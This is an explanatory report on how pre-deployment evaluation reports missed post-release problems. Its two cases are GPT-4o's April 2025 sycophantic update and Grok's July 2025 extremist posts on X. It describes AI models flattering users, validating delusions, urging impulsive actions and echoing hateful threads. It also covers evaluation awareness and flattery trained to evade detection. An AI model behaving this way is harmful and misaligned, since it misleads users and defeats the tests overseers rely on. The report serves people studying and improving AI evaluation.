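# Post-release problems that pre-deployment evaluation reports missed

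## What evaluation reports cover and how models change after them

An evaluation report is an AI developer's published account of the tests it ran on a model before release. Most developers call it a system card or model card, and customers, regulators and outside researchers read it to learn how dangerous or unreliable the model may be. Some problems have still been discovered only after the public began using the model. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published extremist posts on the social network X. After such an incident the developer may publish a postmortem, which explains what went wrong and why nobody caught it. Readers can often tell whether the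 developer could have known about the problem before release by comparing the postmortem with the earlier evaluation report.

### Who publishes evaluation reports, and when

Most large developers publish evaluation reports, each in its own format. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares these reports, covers 28 models from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Some jurisdictions now have reporting requirements, but developers still decide most of what the reports contain.

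The report usually appears on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, came out with the model on September 3, 2026. For the GPT-5.6 family, however, OpenAI published a card while the models were still in preview and promised an updated one for general release. A later model may get only a supplement to an existing report, such as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

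Developers do most of the testing themselves, as the journalist Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. They also invite outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testers sometimes disagree with the developer. OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

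### What a report usually contains

OpenAI's Astra card is a fair example of a long, current report. Its contents list has seven main groups of tests.

| Group | What the tests examine |
|---|---|
| Model safety | Handling of harmful requests, with separate tests for users under 18, for images and for tasks in which the model takes actions |
| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) and to prompt injection (hostile instructions, often hidden in material that the model reads) |
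| Health | Answers to health questions, and simulated conversations about mental health |
| Hallucinations | False statements, including performance in cases that users had flagged |
| Alignment | Whether the model keeps to its restrictions, deceives users about its work or does damage in realistic workplaces |
| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can detect bad behavior from the model's written reasoning and its actions |
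| Preparedness | Dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks |

In the last group, OpenAI measures how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or it acted without authorization. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this group under three headings: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High scores mean the model could do more harm, so OpenAI must then add protections.

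Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers many of the same topics but organizes them differently. It includes evaluations of catastrophic risk under the company's own policy, cyber evaluations, tests of harmful and harmless requests, and tests of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models Anthropic compared.

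Several methods recur across these groups. The simplest is the offline evaluation, which tests the model on a fixed set of prompts without real users. Red teaming is more open-ended, with people or other AI models trying to make the model misbehave. For one set of jailbreak tests on Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to test whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. A/B tests come later, usually when a developer updates a product. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI includes A/B tests in its review of such updates.

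A blocking evaluation is a test that stops a model's release if the model fails it. Developers only track the results of other tests. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment evaluations for Astra even before its own staff could use the model.

OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in the Astra card that the error rates do not represent average use. It also ran those tests, and the jailbreak tests, without the safeguards that the product adds to the model. This is a sensible way to study the model itself, since a good filter could hide a weak model, but the scores do not measure how the product behaves or how often users will encounter problems.

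In a newer method called deployment simulation, OpenAI replays past user conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. For Astra, the company used more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, though employees may use Codex differently from the public. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was compared with.

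### What users get besides the tested model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, a large training run on text, gives the model its general abilities. The second, post-training, shapes how the model behaves toward users. Much of post-training relies on a reward signal, a score for the model's answers that is used to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. If the developer does more post-training after release, it gets new weights, which it can offer under the old name.

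Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same. The developer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation and can rewrite them without retraining the model. The system prompt is part of the product layer, which is everything around the model that affects its output, including tools, memory, default settings and the software that manages the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* separates protections in the model, such as safety training, from protections in the product, such as limits on the agent's network access.

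The product layer may even determine which model answers. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. For blocked biology requests, Opus 5 answers. Anthropic adjusts these classifiers from version to version. Help Net Security reports the company's early figure of about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's wider safety margin against jailbreaks as temporary, so readers of that model's card should expect the product to change.

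Finally, a model's answers can be affected by serving, the work of running the model for its users. A developer may run the same weights on several kinds of chip, and chips and their software round numbers slightly differently. A language model writes by choosing one word fragment after another according to calculated probabilities, so a small numerical difference can alter one choice, which then affects every later choice. Most such differences are harmless, but a fault in the serving software can spoil a model's answers even when its weights and instructions are exactly those the developer tested.

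An invented chatbot, Alder, shows how these changes add up:

1. In March the developer tests a fixed version of Alder, publishes the evaluation report and releases the model.
2. In April it adds a line to the system prompt that asks for warmer, shorter answers.
3. In May it does more post-training, with users' thumbs-up ratings in the reward signal, and swaps in the new weights.
4. In June it switches on memory of past conversations and loosens a classifier that had blocked harmless questions.
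5. In July it moves a third of its users to a different kind of chip.

A user who selects "Alder" in August gets different weights, instructions, memory and filters than in March, and perhaps different hardware. The March report describes a system that the developer no longer offers, though everything in it may still be correct.

Developers disclose some of the changes they make to models after release. OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, 2026. Fifteen days later it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an "October 2026 update" of the two models, which kept their names. OpenAI also identifies some versions by date. In *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the Polish outlet Geekweek quotes the company on the November 23 version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. Such changes also make reports harder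 to compare. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions and so differ from the figures it gave at launch.

### Five questions about a missed problem

When a problem appears after release, it helps to ask first whether the developer tested for the behavior. The headings of the evaluation report show some of what was tested, but a missing heading is only weak evidence that the developer ran no test, because the developer may not have published the results.

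An evaluation may miss a problem because it tests the model under conditions unlike real use. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single message may comply after twenty messages of gradual reframing. According to Kumari, Anthropic raised the concern in a research paper of November 13, 2026 that tests with single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. The model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

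Unless the developer admits it or an employee speaks up, outsiders can seldom find out whether someone noticed the problem but others overruled the warning or left it out of the report. They can often tell from dates whether the problem entered after the report, through a new system prompt, further post-training or a change in the serving software.

An evaluation can also miss a behavior because it is too rare to show up in the sample. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, and the developer tests 5,000 conversations of the same kind. The chance of seeing no instance is (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000, or about 95%. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to Geekweek, and if each had a single conversation, the same behavior would occur about 12,000 times. Testing more conversations helps, but the limit on what could be missed falls slowly. As a rule of thumb, if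 *n* independent trials produce no instance, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So a behavior that never appeared in 54,000 representative tasks could still occur about once in 18,000.

A report can miss a problem for more than one reason. For example, a developer may release an update after the report and not test it for the fault it introduces.

### Failures of testing and failures of reporting

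Suppose a developer checks a model's advice on medicines only in English. After release, users in Brazil discover that the model confuses two dosage units when it writes in Portuguese. This is a failure of testing, because nobody at the company knew about the problem and the company honestly reported what its staff had found.

Suppose that testers at another developer find that a model invents court rulings when it summarizes long legal files, and they record this in an internal memo. The company releases the model anyway and publishes an evaluation report that gives good accuracy scores on short questions and doesn't mention long files. The testers found the problem but the company left it out of the report, so even a law firm that read the report carefully would have been misled.

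The two failures call for different remedies. The Portuguese error calls for wider tests, since more disclosure alone would not have revealed it. The invented rulings would have troubled fewer people if the company had published one more paragraph. Both remedies apply when a developer chose not to run an easy test, because it can at least list the obvious missing tests in its report.

### What known cases can and cannot establish

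Most of the evidence about missed problems comes from postmortems written by the developer concerned. The developer holds the logs, internal messages and test results, and chooses which of them to publish. It also has an interest in blaming a subtle technical fault, which is less embarrassing than an ignored warning. A detailed postmortem that admits mistakes deserves some credit, but outsiders can rarely check it in full. Hindsight also distorts the picture, because a faint warning among hundreds of test results looks clearer once everyone knows the outcome.

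A deeper difficulty is how cases are selected. A problem becomes a known case only if users notice it, enough of them complain and someone traces the cause. Screenshots of flattery and extremist posts spread quickly, but people might never notice that a model's tax advice has become slightly worse. Developers that publish little will also supply few cases, however many problems their models have had.

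The public also rarely learns about problems that testing caught, since developers fix them before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks slip. Nobody publishes a full count of such catches, so no one can calculate the miss rate, the share of all problems that testing failed to find. Seven known misses would mean a miss rate of 50% if testing had caught seven other problems, but 1% if it had caught 693.

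## GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and had updated it several times without changing its name. The April 25 update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI then published two explanations, the second of which described its review process in enough detail for outsiders to trace the mistake from training to release.

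### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI offered the new version only in ChatGPT, not through the API that outside developers use. Researchers usually run automated tests through an API, so few outsiders could have measured the update systematically in its first days.

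Altman acknowledged early on that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix, according to a report on the launch by the technology news site The Decoder. He later wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, in a post that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced. If so, the problem began before the April 25 update, which made it much worse.

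Users posted examples throughout the weekend. In one that Willison quoted, a user described a plan to sell novelty products made of excrement. ChatGPT called one of them "pure genius" and said that the real product was a feeling. When a Futurism reporter asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a sycophant, it replied with a compliment, saying that people who ask such "sharp, critical questions" don't usually behave like sycophants.

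Users also reported more worrying answers, in which the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, with possible risks to users' mental health. The screenshots are good evidence that the behavior occurred, but people tend to share the most absurd answers, so it is hard to judge from them how common it was. OpenAI did not say how often it occurred in either of its posts.

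OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

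### How the training produced flattery

The fullest account of the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on May 2, a week after the release. OpenAI called this account its "early assessment", and it wrote that the changes "may have played a part", so the explanation is the developer's best guess at the time. It runs as follows:

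1. OpenAI takes a model that has finished its first large training run and trains it to imitate good answers, which people or existing models have written.
2. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.
3. For the April update, OpenAI had several candidate improvements, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.
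4. OpenAI combined them in one model. One of the changes was an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.
5. Together, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but a small invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a user wants to put all his savings into a weak business idea, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, which measures how much users enjoy an answer, scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the second signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the total reward is:

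reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × enjoyment score

The candid answer then leads the flattering one by 0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.6*w*, or 0.3 − 0.9*w*. Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to the weight of enjoyment. With either change alone, *w* is 0.2 and the candid answer still leads by 0.12. With both, *w* is 0.4 and the flattering answer leads by 0.06, so training pushes the model toward flattery. A team that tested the changes one at a time would not have seen this reversal.

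User ratings are an obvious source of sycophancy. Someone who has just shared a poem or a plan may well give praise a thumbs-up and criticism a thumbs-down, even if the criticism would have been more useful later. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

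The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. The older prompt apparently included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". Willison wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed removing this line as part of the fix, but that he had decided to believe it in the absence of a denial. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

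In its May 2 post, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Training was probably still the larger cause. The company changed the prompt on Sunday night but replaced the whole model the next day. It later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

### What each review stage showed

OpenAI put the update through several kinds of review before release. The first was a set of offline evaluations covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", including those for behavior. A model that praises a foolish plan can still solve equations and write pleasant conversation, and OpenAI conceded that the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

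OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. The sessions partly worked, since some testers indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. However, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody recognized in time that this might be what the testers had sensed.

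OpenAI then ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who asks for help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. A user who shows the model a bad business plan fits neither group, because he isn't malicious and nothing in his message suggests danger. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

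Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The company judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The ratings were not an independent check, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones. If users reward flattery, it raises the model's score in both training and the test, and a larger test would not have fixed this. Users may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, which their reaction to a single answer would not show.

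OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It had research projects on related behavior, including mirroring (a model imitating the user's attitude) and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the testers' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

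*Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a commentary on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes the decision to release the update to the fact that tests for catastrophic risks could block a launch but signals about personality could not. Even if OpenAI had added a sycophancy score in early 2025, it might have only tracked the score, as it did its results for hallucination and deception. A poor score could then have been outweighed by the A/B test, as the experts' impressions were.

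Testers of a new personality will often say that something feels different, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated this one in an afternoon by showing both versions the same twenty bad ideas and comparing the replies.

### What the public could read

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated August 8, 2024, describes how the company tested GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released the model for text by then, and much of the card covers the risks of its new voice. OpenAI tested whether the model would imitate a user's voice without permission, identify people from recordings, guess at their personal traits or produce forbidden content in speech. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, took part.

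The card also gives OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o's dangerous capabilities, which were low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action, and borderline medium risk for persuasion. The persuasion tests measured how far the model could shift people's political opinions. They did not measure sycophancy, in which the model shifts toward the opinions the user already has.

The card contains no test of sycophancy and doesn't mention the term. Its closest passage is about emotional reliance. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, for instance telling it "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and called for research over longer periods, but reported no measurement. It also described its models as deferential, but meant only that they let users interrupt them.

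A thorough sycophancy test in August 2024 could not have detected the fault in the April model, because OpenAI had not yet done the training that caused it. But the test could have provided a baseline. If OpenAI had then tested each later version, it might have noticed the increase in sycophancy that Altman attributed to more than one update.

OpenAI did not publish a separate system card for the April update. It explained in its May 2 post that it describes safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", and it regarded this update as fairly subtle. The original model's card was therefore still the only full report on GPT-4o, although OpenAI had by then made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. In August 2026 the card still had no note about the episode.

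OpenAI described the update to users in a paragraph of its *Model Release Notes*. The April 25 entry listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. OpenAI did not disclose the new reward signal or its testers' doubts, and it shared no benchmark results with the launch. Eight months earlier, in an entry for August 12, 2024, it had acknowledged that it would like to tell users exactly how the updated GPT-4o's answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes in behavior was still a research problem.

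BGR criticized the lack of detail on the weekend of the release, before OpenAI withdrew the update. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that OpenAI's "least transparent release in a while" had led directly to a crisis. Better release notes would not have prevented the flattery, since OpenAI had not identified it. But if OpenAI had disclosed that it now rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, outsiders would have had a good reason to look for flattery on the first day.

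### Sycophancy tests before and after the update

OpenAI could have based a test on existing research. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short biography of an invented user, such as a political conservative, and then asked a question on which that user would have a view. A model was sycophantic if it adjusted its answer to suit the biography. The researchers released their questions, so other developers could use them.

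*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in October 2023, described behavior closer to that of the April update. The researchers tested five AI assistants, including two of OpenAI's, on four kinds of task. In one, the user said they liked or disliked a text, such as an argument or a poem, and asked the assistant to comment on it. The assistants commented more warmly on the same text when the user liked it. In another, the user questioned a correct answer, and the assistants often abandoned it. The researchers also examined data in which people had chosen between pairs of answers, and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This finding was a public warning about the kind of signal that OpenAI added in April 2025.

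These tests would have needed some adaptation, because they use short, artificial exchanges and would not have covered ChatGPT's memory or encouragement that builds up over many messages. But the task in which a model comments on a text is very similar to the case of the excrement business, and OpenAI could have run it on two versions of a model in a day.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also asks what such tests would have shown. No published result shows this for the April version, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and has since used other versions of GPT-4o for comparison.

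After the rollback, OpenAI began to build sycophancy evaluations into its release process. It published results three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The offline test used messages that resemble real use and could provoke a sycophantic answer.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, which answers most questions | 0.052 |
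| gpt-5-thinking, for harder problems | 0.040 |

OpenAI gave the first two scores in the wrong order in the accompanying text, but the table in the card clearly shows that gpt-5-main did better, with a score a little over a third of GPT-4o's. OpenAI also took preliminary measurements in early A/B tests, using a random sample of answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

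The measurement on real users is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of test messages. But it gives only the relative change, and OpenAI didn't disclose the starting rate, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The figures also compare GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, so they don't show how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was than the April update, which was presumably worse.

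The offline scores also call for caution because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a measure closely related to the one it reported. It scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal. This is a direct way to reduce the behavior, but the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scoring system detects. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the crude kind in the short term, but worries that training against the visible behavior will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, which he considers more dangerous. The fall in measured sycophancy among real users only partly weakens the objection, because any scoring system that overlooks the same forms of flattery would miss them there too.

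OpenAI extended its tests again with an update of October 3, 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which the company had discussed but not measured in the GPT-4o card fourteen months earlier.

### OpenAI's two explanations and their critics

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on April 29. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Much of the post is about remedies, with OpenAI promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer a choice of default personalities. The post did not mention the review stages, the missing sycophancy tests or the testers' doubts. A reader could have concluded that the cause was an understandable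 training error and that nobody had noticed a problem before launch.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog note, Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". Two days later, he was much happier with the second post, which reminded him of a good postmortem of a service outage. The main improvement was the account of the launch decision. Without it, the public would not have known that OpenAI had run no sycophancy test or that it had set aside its experts' impressions. Both facts are more embarrassing than the training error described in the first post.

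The two posts are not fully consistent. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it said the April update had introduced an additional reward signal based on this feedback. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings in some other way. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be their first use as a reward, since OpenAI had collected them for years.

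OpenAI's second post also omits the test scores, the size of the A/B test and the number of testers who had doubts. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz found enough information to judge the launch decision, and he criticized it severely. He thought that OpenAI had revealed much less about how the sycophancy arose.

His main complaint about the decision is that OpenAI didn't test for one of the most likely faults, although doing so would not have been hard, and then ignored the experts who "noticed and raised the alarm". The first criticism holds up well against the earlier research. The second is somewhat too strong if OpenAI's account is accurate, since the testers reported a vague unease and didn't identify the fault. Willison makes the milder criticism that the company let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI accepted that point and promised to treat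 hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.

OpenAI conceded less about user ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop using such ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessment. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That reasonably defends thumbs-down ratings, but does little to justify thumbs-up ratings, which are more likely to cause flattery. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily, which would reduce the problem without removing the signal. Faulty reward signals caused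 trouble again in later models.

Mowshowitz also sees a commercial motive. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025), he argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement", or training its product to keep people using it. OpenAI's description gives this some support, because the company counted patterns of use among its A/B test results and launched the update based on users' reactions. But the description doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted a flattering model, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Adler told Fortune he found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those in the Model Spec.

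OpenAI also admitted to communication errors, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. Its later release notes allow a partial check on whether it kept these promises. In January 2026 it announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality system prompt, which it could easily have made without telling anyone. For a voice update in June 2025, it listed known faults, including unexpected changes in pitch and occasional sounds resembling advertisements. But when it changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and of GPT-5.3 Instant in March, it described only improvements.

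## Grok's extremist posts of July 2025 and later image edits

xAI offers its chatbot Grok through an app and a website, through an API for other companies, and through an account on X called @grok. Any X user can type "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies in the same thread, where everyone can read it. A bad answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, but @grok publishes every answer at once. It also reads posts by strangers before it writes. In July 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, this version of Grok published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler.

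### The posts and the shutdown

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend, the company told Grok in its published system prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

The extremist posts drew wide attention on July 8. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) describes several. In one, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and treated her Jewish-sounding surname as part of a pattern. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok named Hitler and spoke approvingly of camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game version of Hitler. Poland said it would report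 xAI to the European Commission over Grok's insults to Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan.

xAI gave its own account in a thread on X, which a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces at length. The main events were as follows, with clock times in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7, about 11 PM | An update to the software around @grok goes live |
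| July 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| July 8, about 3:13 PM | xAI switches @grok off on X, after 16 hours |
| July 9 | Musk blames the bot's compliance with users, and xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| Night of July 11–12 | xAI apologizes and publishes its explanation |

Grok 4 did not write the posts. CBS News attributed them to Grok 3, the model that xAI had released in February.

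### How old instructions returned

xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". "Upstream" here means software that does its work before the model writes anything. In outline, the bot works like this:

1. A user tags @grok in a thread.
2. Software gathers the posts and adds xAI's standing instructions.
3. The model receives all of this as one text and writes a reply.
4. The software publishes the reply under the @grok name.

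According to xAI, the July 7 update caused the software to append a set of instructions that the company had retired. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to find out which parts mattered, and blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post already said.

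This combination is dangerous. Suppose one user complains in a thread that the bus drivers in his town are lazy, another adds an insult about where the drivers come from, and a third tags @grok and asks what it thinks. A bot told to be accurate might reply that nobody has offered any evidence. If it is told to match the tone, sound like a person and not worry about giving offense, the easiest reply is another insult. xAI described much the same effect. It said Grok put agreement with earlier posts ahead of refusing "unsavory requests", and so reinforced hate speech already in the thread.

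Grok's fault resembles the one in GPT-4o, since both systems went along with users. But OpenAI had trained the tendency into its model and had to replace the model, while xAI says it could fix the problem by deleting a block of text.

### Whether the model was also at fault

In the same thread, xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk's explanations only partly agree with this. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reported that he also blamed "a system prompt regression", a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. That explanation agrees with xAI's. On July 12, however, he wrote that he had spent several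 hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the model produced by the first large training run, before post-training. He promised that the next foundation model would be much better.

Musk had made a similar complaint in June, when he criticized the "garbage" in foundation models and planned to retrain Grok on rewritten data, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). His July 12 post was about how hard it is to keep Grok from both left-wing and Nazi extremes, so he may have meant the general difficulty of steering it and not the events of July 8. Even so, around the time his company blamed a few lines of instructions for the problem, he was saying that the system prompt could not solve it.

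His complaint about manipulation doesn't explain every case either. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. xAI's account can explain these replies if the hostile material was elsewhere in the thread, but then the users who tagged the bot were not manipulating it.

xAI's experiments can't settle the question, because they varied the instructions and not the model. A fuller comparison would have four parts.

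| | With the old instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | Hateful posts | Normal behavior, according to xAI |
| Another developer's model | xAI reported no test | xAI reported no test |

The top row is good evidence that the instructions triggered the behavior. If another company's model had stayed polite when given the same text, the cause would have been the instructions combined with something about Grok's training. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison (2025), thought this likely. He argued that a small change to a system prompt can't push other models into Nazism, so xAI must be laxer about safety in the model itself.

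Two other pieces of weak evidence support the same conclusion. According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that developers normally add after the first training run. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, states on its catalog page *Grok 4* that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offers in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content. However, the July posts came from Grok 3.

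The age of the instructions raises another doubt. One of the retired lines was an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had added a very similar one to the prompt two months earlier. If Grok followed much of this text in May without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July, perhaps the other lines, the model or the way users provoked it. xAI did not say when it had last used the instructions or how Grok had behaved with them.

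xAI's explanation left out the "politically incorrect" line, which the company had deliberately added a few days before the posts. xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt afterward, but Grok 4's prompt contained a version of it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The removal suggests that someone at xAI thought the line might have contributed. The most reasonable reading is that the instructions triggered the posts and the model's weak safeguards made them possible.

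### Why earlier safeguards did not help

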